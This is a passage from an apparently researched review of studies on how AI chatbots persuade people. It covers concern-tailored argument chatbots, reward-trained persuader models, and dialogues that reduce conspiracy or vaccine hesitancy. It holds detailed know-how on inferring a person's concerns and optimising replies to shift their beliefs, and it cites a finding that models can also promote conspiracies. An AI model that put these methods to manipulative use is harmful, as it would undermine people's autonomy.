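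The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a program built around the model that had beaten them. They could argue with the model, read its prompt, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and look up what the model would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

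Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, whereas the models averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to about 50 words per message and delayed their replies by about 92 seconds. These changes reduced the models' persuasiveness by 4.2 points, leaving them no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

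The slowed models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37. This is stronger evidence for the information account than the differences between prompts, because the instruction to use facts stayed the same. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But people also rated the slowed models about 12 points lower for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well they felt understood. A 50-word reply has less room for facts and for responding to what someone has just said, so reduced responsiveness could explain part of the drop in persuasion.

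The number of claims alone doesn't explain how persuasive the coached debaters were either. The published figures imply they made four or five claims per conversation, well under half as many as the slowed models, but they were equally persuasive. They may have picked better facts or answered people more skilfully, or the first few facts in a conversation may produce most of the persuasive effect.

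## How programs work out a person's concerns and use them

To answer someone skilfully, a persuader has to work out what that person cares about. Anthony Hunter, Emmanuel Hadoux, Lisa Chalaguine and colleagues, most of them at University College London, built chatbots to do this between 2019 and 2021. The chatbots couldn't write arguments, so they chose them from a stored collection. This limited them as persuaders, but it lets us see how each one identified a concern and what it did next.

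### Argument graphs and concern labels

An argument graph shows arguments as points, with an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. *Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) gives an example in which the goal is to persuade people to cycle to work. The objection that city cycling is dangerous attacks the goal, and the reply that bright clothing makes it much safer attacks the objection. Another objection is rain, and the reply is that people can carry their work clothes in a bag. Someone might then object that changing clothes is a hassle.

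The chatbot states its goal, the user raises an objection, and the chatbot replies with an argument that attacks the objection. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the classical theory, an argument is justified only if other arguments defend it against every attack. By that standard, the cycling chatbot wins once it has answered every objection. But people can hear an answer to every objection and remain unconvinced, so Hunter's team measured persuasion by asking users what they believed at the end.

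The arguments often came from crowds of people recruited online. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) describe a chatbot that encouraged people to eat less meat. They asked 40 meat eaters why they ate it, and a program grouped similar answers, which left six common reasons. The most popular was that meat tastes good. Other people wrote counterarguments, which nobody checked for accuracy, and a further group voted for the ones that made their point best.

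A chatbot may have several replies to the same objection, and labelling each reply with the concerns it addresses helps the chatbot choose. Chalaguine and colleagues used two labels, "health" for arguments about consequences for the reader and "environment" for arguments about consequences for anyone or anything else.

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, had a crowd label the arguments for a chatbot about university tuition fees. At least 40 people read each argument and chose up to three concerns from a list that included fairness, student finances and employment. The team kept the most popular concern and any other with more than half as many votes. An argument with 20 votes for employment, 12 for fairness and 8 for the economy would get the labels employment and fairness.

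### Two users with the same beliefs

Suppose Ana and Ben both tell a chatbot that they eat meat because it tastes good. Both believe that eating less of it would lower their cholesterol and that farmers clear forests to raise cattle. But Ana worries mainly about her health, and Ben about the environment.

The chatbot tells Ana that eating less meat would lower her risk of heart disease, and tells Ben that it would reduce deforestation. Both object that they couldn't give up meat altogether. The chatbot suggests that each of them try one meat-free day a week. It tells Ana that even one day would cut her saturated fat, and tells Ben that it would save land and water.

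If the chatbot had swapped its replies to Ana and Ben, they would have agreed with them just as much but would have had less reason to change what they eat. Chalaguine and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing two versions of their chatbot. One gave people 12 arguments about their own concern, and the other gave them six about each of two concerns. People disagreed with about 3.5 of the 12 arguments on average in both cases, but those who heard only about their own concern became more willing to eat less meat.

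### Asking, classifying and predicting

The simplest way to find out someone's concern is to ask. The meat chatbot had people choose between health and the environment at the start, and did not interpret anything they typed afterwards.

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, tried to identify the concern from what people wrote. Their chatbot defended British tuition fees and drew on a crowd-sourced collection of 1,288 arguments. When a user typed an objection, the program did three things:

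- It looked for the stored argument whose wording was most similar.
- A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, predicted which of five concerns the objection was about. The researchers had defined the concerns by key words, such as "loan" and "debt" for student finance.
- It chose a counterargument that attacked the stored argument and addressed the same concern.

For example, someone might write that people from poor backgrounds can't afford university. The classifier should label this as a concern about fairness, and the chatbot would then pick a reply about fairness instead of one about taxes. If the chatbot found no similar argument, or no reply with the right label, it used one of seven stock arguments for keeping fees.

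Hadoux and colleagues predicted concerns from personal data instead. They had 110 people rank the concerns by importance, take a ten-question personality test, and give details such as their age, sex and number of children. A program learned from these answers to estimate what share of people with a given profile would rank one concern above another. For instance, its estimate of the share who would rank the economy above fairness depended on how conscientious and how neurotic they were.

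In the terms used for language models, the chatbots that asked about or classified people's concerns were responsive, and the one that predicted concerns from personality and age used profile personalisation.

### Combining concerns with beliefs

An argument about Ana's health will not persuade her if she thinks it is false. Hadoux and colleagues therefore gave their chatbot a model of both the user's concerns and the user's beliefs.

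The belief model assigned each argument a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The starting values came from crowdsourced ratings by 80 people per argument. Because people often split into groups with different beliefs, the model stored the whole spread of ratings instead of just the average. It then estimated how beliefs would change during a conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user's belief in a claim starts at 0.8, falls to 0.32 after an objection, and rises to 0.71 after a reply to the objection.

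The chatbot looked for the conversation with the highest reward:

reward = concern score × predicted belief in the goal at the end

The concern score is high when the chatbot's replies address what matters most to the user. When the chatbot chooses between two replies that each address a different concern, the chosen reply's score is 1 minus the share of similar people who would rank the other concern higher. For a longer conversation, the chatbot averages the scores of its replies.

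Suppose 80% of people like Ana put health above the environment, and 80% of people like Ben do the opposite. Ana and Ben hold the same beliefs, so suppose also that either reply would leave both with a belief of 0.6 that they should eat less meat.

| | Reply about health | Reply about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

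Suppose Ana doesn't believe the claim about heart disease, so the health reply would leave her belief in the goal at 0.1. The reward for that reply falls to 0.08, so the chatbot would get a higher reward by talking to her about forests.

The best reply also depends on what the user might say next, because a strong argument is less useful if it invites an objection that the chatbot can't answer. There were too many possible conversations to check them all, so the chatbot used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by the Go program AlphaGo. It simulated 1,000 continuations of the conversation, using its models of the user to predict their objections, and spent more of the simulations on replies that had led to high rewards. It then sent the most promising reply, waited for the user's real answer and searched again. Each search took between half a second and five seconds.

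### Results with real people

Each experiment compared a chatbot that used concerns with one that ignored them. The table shows the average changes in intention or opinion, converted to a 100-point scale. One of the two versions of the meat chatbot kept asking people who agreed with an argument why they still ate meat.

| Chatbot | How it found the concern | People | Change with concerns | Change without | Difference |
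|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, ordinary version | Asked | 50 and 50 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Meat, version with repeated question | Asked | 50 and 50 | 11 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Fees (2020) | Classified what people wrote | 50 and 50 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Fees (2021) | Predicted from a profile | 126 and 119 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The meat experiments are the best evidence that addressing a person's own concerns makes a chatbot more persuasive. Both chatbots presented 12 arguments, so the number of facts was probably similar, and a mixture of health and environmental arguments is a reasonable generic message. With the ordinary version, 28 of the 50 people who heard only about their own concern became more willing to eat less meat, compared with 12 of the 50 who heard the mixture. However, people rated their willingness immediately after the chat, and nobody recorded what they ate.

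The 15.5-point difference in the 2020 experiment is harder to interpret. The team used conversations with the ordinary chatbot to train the other chatbot's classifier, so at least some people must have used the ordinary one first. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

The stock arguments could also explain some of the difference. A crowd had voted them the best available, and they made up seven of the 12 arguments in an average chat. The chatbot that used concerns gave a stock argument whenever it had no reply with the right label, so it may have used them more often than the ordinary chatbot did. Of 50 people, 31 called its arguments relevant without reservation, compared with 21 for the ordinary chatbot, but people were no more likely to say that it had understood them.

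Hadoux and colleagues concluded that their advanced system was better than the ordinary one because only the advanced system produced a statistically significant change in people's beliefs. This doesn't follow, because one change can be significant and another not even when the two are almost equal. Here they differed by only 0.4 points, far too little for a study of 245 people to detect.

The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of using concerns, because the ordinary system chose at random and ignored beliefs too. The ordinary system left at least one objection unanswered more often than the advanced system. When the chatbot answered every objection, people who used the ordinary system moved slightly further (3.4 points against 2.8).

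Across these experiments, chatbots that learned the concern from the person did much better than the one that guessed it from a profile. This difference in method plausibly explains the gap, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Personality and demographics may be poor guides to what someone cares about, and 110 people is a small sample to learn from. Among 100 meat eaters, Chalaguine and colleagues found no link between the types of argument that appealed to people and their age, gender, education, occupation or number of children.

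The reasons people gave for their choices matched the arguments they chose. Those who mentioned health picked 71% of the arguments about personal consequences and 21% of the others. But this is partly circular, because the researchers had asked them to explain why those arguments appealed to them.

### Language models without a graph

A language model can do all these jobs without a graph or a separate classifier. If someone writes that they would support a new hospital but their mother couldn't get there by bus, the model can identify the concern as transport and write a reply about bus routes, even if nobody has stored an argument on the subject. Researchers can also supply the concern directly, as in a vaccine trial that put parents' main concern in the prompt.

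The disadvantage is that we can't see how the model chose its reply. A graph shows which concern the program identified and which alternatives it had. With a language model, researchers have to test whether it has understood the person.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, tested this with 525 conversations that language models had written, on subjects from education to technology. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In one conversation, Bob tries to persuade Alice to tour a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. Eight models, most of them from 2024, answered multiple-choice questions about conversations like this one:

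| Question | Chance | Eight models | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the persuader want? | 50% | 59–99% | 99% | 100% |
| What does the persuader think the persuadee's attitude is? | 25% | 66–89% | 89% | 92% |
| Is the persuadee likely to go along with the proposal? | 33% | 50–71% | 50% | 85% |
| Which strategy will the persuader use next? | 25% | 59–73% | 73% | 87% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to follow how a persuadee's wishes change. The scores support this, but GPT-4o's are odd. Of the eight models, it was the best at judging the persuadee's attitude and the worst at judging whether they would go along, although the two questions are closely related.

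The answer key may be part of the problem. At one point Alice says the tour sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for, and the correct answer is that she is neutral. After Bob's next message, she calls the tour intriguing but still wants to shop, and the correct answer is that she is unlikely to go. Her two replies are hard to tell apart. People still scored 85%, so the ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

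The strategy question is a weak test of whether a model can use what it has inferred, because the model has to identify the strategy Bob used next in the script, such as stressing how rare the flowers are, rather than the one that would work best on Alice. Asking the models to reason step by step helped most of them with this question but did little to improve their understanding of Alice. All eight models are now several generations old, so newer ones may well score higher.

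### Rewarding a model for changes in a simulated persuadee

A model can also learn to deal with concerns through practice. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, by having it argue with the larger Qwen3-14B. The larger model played a series of simulated people to persuade, each with a hidden profile that included their reason for resisting. They might hold a firm belief, see the proposal as a threat to their identity, dislike pressure or have mixed feelings.

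Rewarding the persuader only for the outcome is inefficient, because a conversation that ends in agreement doesn't reveal which message helped. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured progress after every reply. They made a temporary copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the persuadee model:

- Has the persuader understood what worries you?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
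- Are you more open to the proposal than before?

The score for each question was the probability the model assigned to "yes" minus the probability it assigned to "no", so it ranged from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn was half the change in the average of the three scores. Using the change prevented the persuader from earning a reward just because a persuadee was receptive from the start.

In one conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to register a study plan and repeat an experiment before publishing. According to his profile, the scientist resists any kind of pressure. After two messages, the average score is still −0.98. The manager then proposes a simple 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and the average rises to 0.45. That message receives a progress reward of about 0.72, most of the total for the conversation.

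The persuader also received a reward for the final decision, from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and another for the quality of its strategy, as judged by a separate model. Liu and colleagues then tested it on 120 new scenarios:

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with all rewards | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
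| Trained without the three questions | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained with only the three questions | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no special training | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no special training | 25.0% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

The three questions raised full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points, with a rough interval from 4 to 29. Liu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences in training may account for some of the increase. The increase came from simulated people who would otherwise have stayed undecided, and rejections did not fall.

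The questions probably helped because they distinguished between conversations with the same result. The persuader practised each scenario four times and learned by comparing its attempts. If all four ended without a decision and received the same strategy score, the other rewards gave it nothing to learn from, but the questions could still show which attempt had come closer.

### Why the model asks questions first

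After training, the model asked about the concerns or circumstances of the person it was trying to persuade in about 80% of its opening messages. In later turns, it offered plans and asked for a decision. Liu and colleagues write that the model learned this pattern from training alone, without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation.

The paper's own prompt makes this hard to accept, because it instructed every persuader, trained or not, to "Diagnose first" and ask about concerns before arguing. The model that judged strategy also gave credit for open questions early on, and one of the three yes-or-no questions was about understanding the persuadee's worries. Training may have made the persuader much better at following this advice, but the persuader didn't have to discover it.

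Asking questions may not be why the trained model succeeded, either. Liu and colleagues labelled all 5,108 messages that it and five untrained models sent during the tests, then checked which kinds of message were linked with progress and with acceptance. Questions about concerns had the strongest link with the reward for progress but no significant link with acceptance. Practical details, such as who would do what and when, had the strongest link with acceptance, but messages with them tended to earn less reward for progress.

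These are correlations, and a question could still help indirectly by revealing what the plan should contain. But they explain why putting more weight on progress was harmful. When Liu and colleagues doubled that weight, full acceptance fell to 30%, although the simulated persuadees' final scores on the three questions were just as high. The model had learned to make them receptive without getting them to decide.

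### Simulated persuadees and real people

None of these scenarios involved real people. Simulated persuadees make it practical to run thousands of practice conversations, but Liu and colleagues made the concerns unusually easy to find by instructing the persuadee model to "State each concern explicitly and in plain language". They also instructed it to accept a reasonable request once the persuader had resolved every meaningful concern.

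One of the simulated people is a hospital doctor who resists a new procedure for detecting sepsis. According to his profile, his current method contributed to two complications that the hospital never disclosed, and he fears that a change would reopen the matter. A real doctor would probably criticise the statistics and keep quiet about the complications. Other people may not know what bothers them, or may give a respectable reason instead of the true one. A program that has practised persuading only people who explain themselves may take the first objection too literally.

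Real people also don't reliably give in when they run out of objections. In Hadoux and colleagues' experiment, the advanced system answered every objection in 104 conversations. Those users moved an average of only 2.8 points out of 100 towards its position, and more than a third moved away from it. People can get an answer to an objection without finding it satisfactory, and a simulated persuadee may be too easily satisfied. PersuasiveToM has a similar weakness, since the persuadee in every source conversation ends up agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it.

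The results also depend on which model plays the person. On a set of 60 scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance from 52% of persuadees played by Qwen3-14B, 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna. It did better than the untrained persuaders with all three, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model. But the kinds of people who were hard to persuade differed between models. People with mixed feelings accepted 12.5% of the time when Qwen3-14B played them and 62.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna did, so at least one of these figures must be wrong for real people with mixed feelings.

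Drawing out a person's concerns may be less useful with real people than in simulations. In the study of 77,000 people, models were less persuasive when they used deep canvassing, which also begins by drawing out a person's views. But deep canvassing spends much longer on questions than Liu and colleagues' model does, so a single opening question might still be worthwhile.

The best test would have the trained and untrained models talk to people with real decisions to make. Researchers can ask for each person's opinion after every message, as Moore and colleagues did with GPT-5, since they can't read probabilities from a person. They could also ask people privately, before the conversation, what worries them most. This would show how often a model finds that concern and whether finding it changes the person's mind.

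## Dialogues about a person's own reasons compared with standard information

A program doesn't have to infer people's concerns if they write them down beforehand. The best-known experiments of this kind are about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that debunking usually fails because it is too general. For example, someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave won't be much swayed by an explanation of why the photographs show no stars.

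### Answering the evidence people gave

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The model then received the participant's own text as the opening message of a conversation, along with the rating. It was instructed to persuade them, in simple language, that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants then rated the statement again. A control group had a similar chat with the model about a neutral topic.

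In the first study, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, but still significant among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Models can also raise belief through similar conversations, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

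The team contacted participants in the first study again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in their belief since the end of the conversation. Such persistence is unusual. In the study of 77,000 people, more than half of the effect of talking to GPT-4o about politics had disappeared after a month. The political effect may have faded faster because people keep hearing new arguments about housing or immigration but seldom hear any about the moon landings.

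*Science*, which published the article, issued a warning about its data in June 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the manuscript and the analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the team released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 originally reported. The fall in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

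The correction doesn't affect the main difficulty in using these studies as evidence about tailoring. The control group talked about a different topic, so the studies measured the persuasive effect of the whole dialogue. No participants were given good arguments against their theory without also having their own evidence addressed.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The same three researchers later tried to find out which parts of the dialogue mattered. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the procedure:

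| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just the facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Told participants that the model would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
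| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted summary | Left participants' evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief first | Took the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

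Only the dialogue without facts was clearly weaker than the baseline. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, which gave the sample as 1,297, described this dialogue's effect as null. The revised figure, a 3.8-point drop in belief, is statistically significant, but belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about an irrelevant topic. The true effect of a dialogue without facts is therefore probably 2 or 3 points.

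The other comparisons are less conclusive than the table suggests. Each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so an ingredient responsible for a third of the effect could easily have gone undetected.

In the original method, the statement that people rated often included the evidence they had cited, so a model might have lowered the rating by refuting a detail without changing their belief in the theory. The abstracted summary left that evidence out. Belief fell at least as much with this version, so people were apparently changing their minds about the theory itself.

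Without facts, GPT-4 said it disagreed and then turned to stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A second model rated these messages about as high on rapport as the baseline ones. The just-the-facts messages scored far lower on rapport but reduced belief as much as the baseline ones did. Being warm and attentive to someone's feelings, which is one way to be responsive, doesn't seem to have contributed much to the persuasion.

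The experiment shows that evidence is necessary for a large effect, but not that the evidence has to address the person's own reasons. When GPT-4 couldn't use facts, it also couldn't answer those reasons properly. For example, it couldn't explain that a rod held up the top edge of the Apollo flag. In the other seven versions, it had both the facts and the person's reasons.

Conversations in the concise version had about half as many words as the baseline ones and a third fewer factual claims (17.7 compared with 26.2). In the study of 77,000 people, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so a conversation with 8.5 fewer claims should be about 2.6 points less persuasive. After adjustment for initial belief, the concise version was instead 2.7 points more effective than the baseline, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 more. Costello and colleagues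 suggest that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount. That would favour tailoring, but it may also be that further facts no longer persuade people after the first dozen or so, whether or not the facts address their own reasons.

### One tailored message

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2 and 903 believers. Some had the full dialogue, some received a single message tailored to what they had written, and a control group talked about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Compared with the control group, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3 points, about 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%).

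The single message could answer the reasons people had given at the start, but not any objections they raised afterwards. The further rounds of dialogue, which included answering those objections, added about 3 points and may have added nothing. About 5% of people left during the dialogue condition, compared with under 1% in the single-message condition. Counting those people as unpersuaded reduces the difference between the conditions to about 2 points.

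Conversation was roughly 50% more persuasive than a single message in the political study, but only about 27% more persuasive here. We would expect a smaller difference if much of the value of a conversation comes from finding out what the other person thinks, because the single message here already used that information. But the subjects, models and messages also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

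Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tailoring in *Dialogues on Democracy*, a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In both dialogues, a model fact-checked the person's specific claim, but one dialogue tailored its arguments to information and the other to values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and the effects of the two dialogues did not differ significantly. The bare statement is a weak generic message, though, because it contained no evidence.

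### A dialogue or a list of facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment in July 2024, days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally, and another in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk. Half of the participants had a dialogue of at least five rounds with a Gemini model, which tried to talk them out of their theory about the event. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with citations to news organisations, and the rest discussed cats and dogs with the model.

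An earlier version of the paper covered only the Trump experiment and reported 789 participants and an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. Only 472 of the 789 held a conspiracy belief, and the full paper shows that the 0.38 is the difference between the dialogue and the chat about pets. The dialogue outperformed the list of facts by 0.32 standard deviations in that experiment and by 0.35 in the other, which had 1,042 believers.

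The next table gives the differences in points out of 100. A negative number means less belief after the dialogue.

| Measure | Trump: compared with pet chat | Trump: compared with fact list | Kirk: compared with pet chat | Kirk: compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 (−9.7 to −1.5) | −7.5 | −6.5 (−9.5 to −3.4) |
| Belief in some cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (−6.4 to 0.0) | −7.5 | −5.9 (−8.2 to −3.6) |
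| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 (−8.4 to −0.6) | −7.6 | −6.2 (−9.1 to −3.4) |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 | −0.1 (−4.5 to 4.4) | +5.1 | +2.2 (−0.7 to 5.1) |

The dialogue did better than the list on most measures, but not significantly better on trust in the official explanation in either experiment. Its advantage on the general question about a cover-up of the Trump shooting fell just short of statistical significance.

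Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the list's effect. In the Trump experiment, the list had about half of the dialogue's effect on the general question about a cover-up but only a fifth of its effect on the person's own theory. Tailoring would produce this pattern, because the list could address the event in general but not each reader's version of it. The pattern is much weaker in the Kirk experiment, where the list had little effect on either measure, and the estimates are too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

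The amount of evidence is unlikely to explain the Trump result, because almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives and the model had hardly any evidence to offer. Gemini relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and pointing out how much was still unknown. It could also argue that a missing explanation is not evidence of a plot, whereas the list gave information about the event. A list that made the general case against believing early rumours might have done better.

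Dropout is another problem. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the dialogue and nobody left while reading the list. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted the people who left as unchanged. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the dialogue may have had no advantage over the list in the Trump experiment, but the Kirk results for the person's own theory, cover-ups and hidden factors still hold. It is unclear whether the advantage lasted, because the analysis of the surveys one and two months later combined the people who had read the list with those who had talked about pets.

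### Parents' reasons for not vaccinating

Standard information did better in a trial on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it.

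Parents first rated the importance of 13 possible reasons for not having had the child vaccinated, such as the vaccine being too new or a need for more information. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, and the average answer was 27. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group received no message. Another read material from their own country's health authority, such as the NHS, for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model the parent's top-rated reason and instructed it to encourage vaccination. One chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and the other used a conversational tone and wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

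| Group | People | Words from the leaflet or model | Effect on intention right away (standard deviations) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health material | 325 | 589–680 | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | Significant | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 324 | 821 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chatbot, short replies | 324 | 373 | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | Significant | Not significant |

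All the effects are relative to the 324 parents who received no message. The immediate effects were roughly 12, 11 and 8 points out of 100, estimated from how much parents' answers varied. The leaflet and the wordier chatbot did about equally well, so the trial found no advantage from knowing the parent's main reason and being able to discuss it.

The later results favour the leaflet, but not decisively, because they compare each group with the parents who received no message, not with the other groups, and only 893 parents stated their intentions after 45 days. None of the interventions increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated, or the number who clicked on a link to book an appointment. Parents may have needed more than 45 days to arrange an appointment.

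If the chatbots worked by answering each parent's main concern, that concern should have become less important to the parent. When Sehgal and colleagues asked about the 13 reasons again, four had become less important in at least one of the three groups that received information, and the average importance of all 13 had fallen in all three, including the leaflet group. This analysis combines parents who had different main reasons, so it can't show whether the reason in each prompt became less important. A more direct test would compare how far each parent's own top reason fell in importance after the leaflet and after the chatbot. It would also need the group that received no message, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

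Exploratory analysis of the conversations does not support the idea that more personal replies worked better. Parents tended to report higher intentions after conversations that stressed outside endorsement and benefits to the community, and lower intentions after personal, empathetic exchanges. However, GPT-4o may have written more sympathetically to the most reluctant parents.

### Why the leaflet held its own

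Time spent is one likely reason. Sehgal and colleagues describe another American trial in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. The HPV trial required everyone to spend at least three minutes. Parents still spent 69 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the leaflet, so even this comparison slightly favoured that chatbot.

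The HPV chatbots also had less information about each person. They started with one reason from a list of 13, whereas GPT-4 Turbo started with a conspiracy believer's own account of the theory and the evidence for it. Parents could say more during the conversation, but they wrote only 63 words on average. "Too new" might mean that a parent distrusts the manufacturer or once read about a side effect, and the label alone doesn't show which.

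The two sets of results may also differ because tailoring helps only when different people need different messages. Many parents share the same reasons for avoiding a vaccine, so health authorities know most of them in advance and can answer several in 600 words. Conspiracy theories vary far more, as does the evidence people give for the same theory. A generic leaflet may therefore be close to the best possible message for parents but miss what matters to most conspiracy believers. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

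The quality of the standard material also matters. Professionals wrote the leaflets to encourage vaccination, whereas the lists about the two shootings were collections of facts.

### What a dialogue changes besides fit

A dialogue may work better than a good fact sheet for reasons unrelated to the person's own concerns. As in the political study, extra time and the effort of writing replies could explain part of the advantage. The conversations about the shootings lasted 6.9 minutes on average. A dialogue of several rounds also usually contains more arguments than a fact sheet, and the model can develop one at length when the reader seems interested.

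The apparent source also differs. To accept a list with citations, readers have to trust news organisations, which some conspiracy believers don't, while a dialogue comes from a machine they may consider neutral. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that the effect of a dialogue was about 2 points larger for each step of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Believers with low trust in AI still moved by about 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found that the dialogues work when people don't know they are talking to an AI. The source may therefore explain part of the advantage over a fact sheet, but the dialogues don't depend on it.

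### Giving people answers meant for somebody else

To isolate the effect of fit, an experiment has to hold all of this constant and change only whose reasons the model answers. Both *Just the Facts* and the paper on the two shootings call for experiments that vary the degree of tailoring. The simplest way would be to swap single tailored messages between participants. This is practical because such a message has most of the effect of a dialogue, and everyone can read one for the same length of time without writing anything.

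Everyone would first write down a theory and their reasons for believing it. The model would then answer each person's reasons in a message of fixed length with a fixed number of factual claims. The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Own answer | The message written for them |
| Swapped answer | A message written for another believer in the same theory who gave different reasons |
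| Generic answer | The model's best case against the theory, written without anyone's reasons |
| Control | A message about something else |

Messages must be swapped only between people who believe the same conspiracy theory. If a person who doubts the moon landings received a message about the Kennedy assassination, the experiment would only show that arguments should be about the right subject. The messages also shouldn't contain phrases such as "you mentioned the flag", because a reader who never mentioned it would notice the mistake and might trust the rest less.

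Comparing answers written for the reader with answers written for someone else shows how much it matters that the evidence addresses the reader's own reasons, since the model, style and amount of evidence are the same. But some of the difference could arise because a mismatched answer is less persuasive than a generic one, as happened in several of the advert studies. Including a generic answer in the comparison shows how much of the difference is due to the mismatch.

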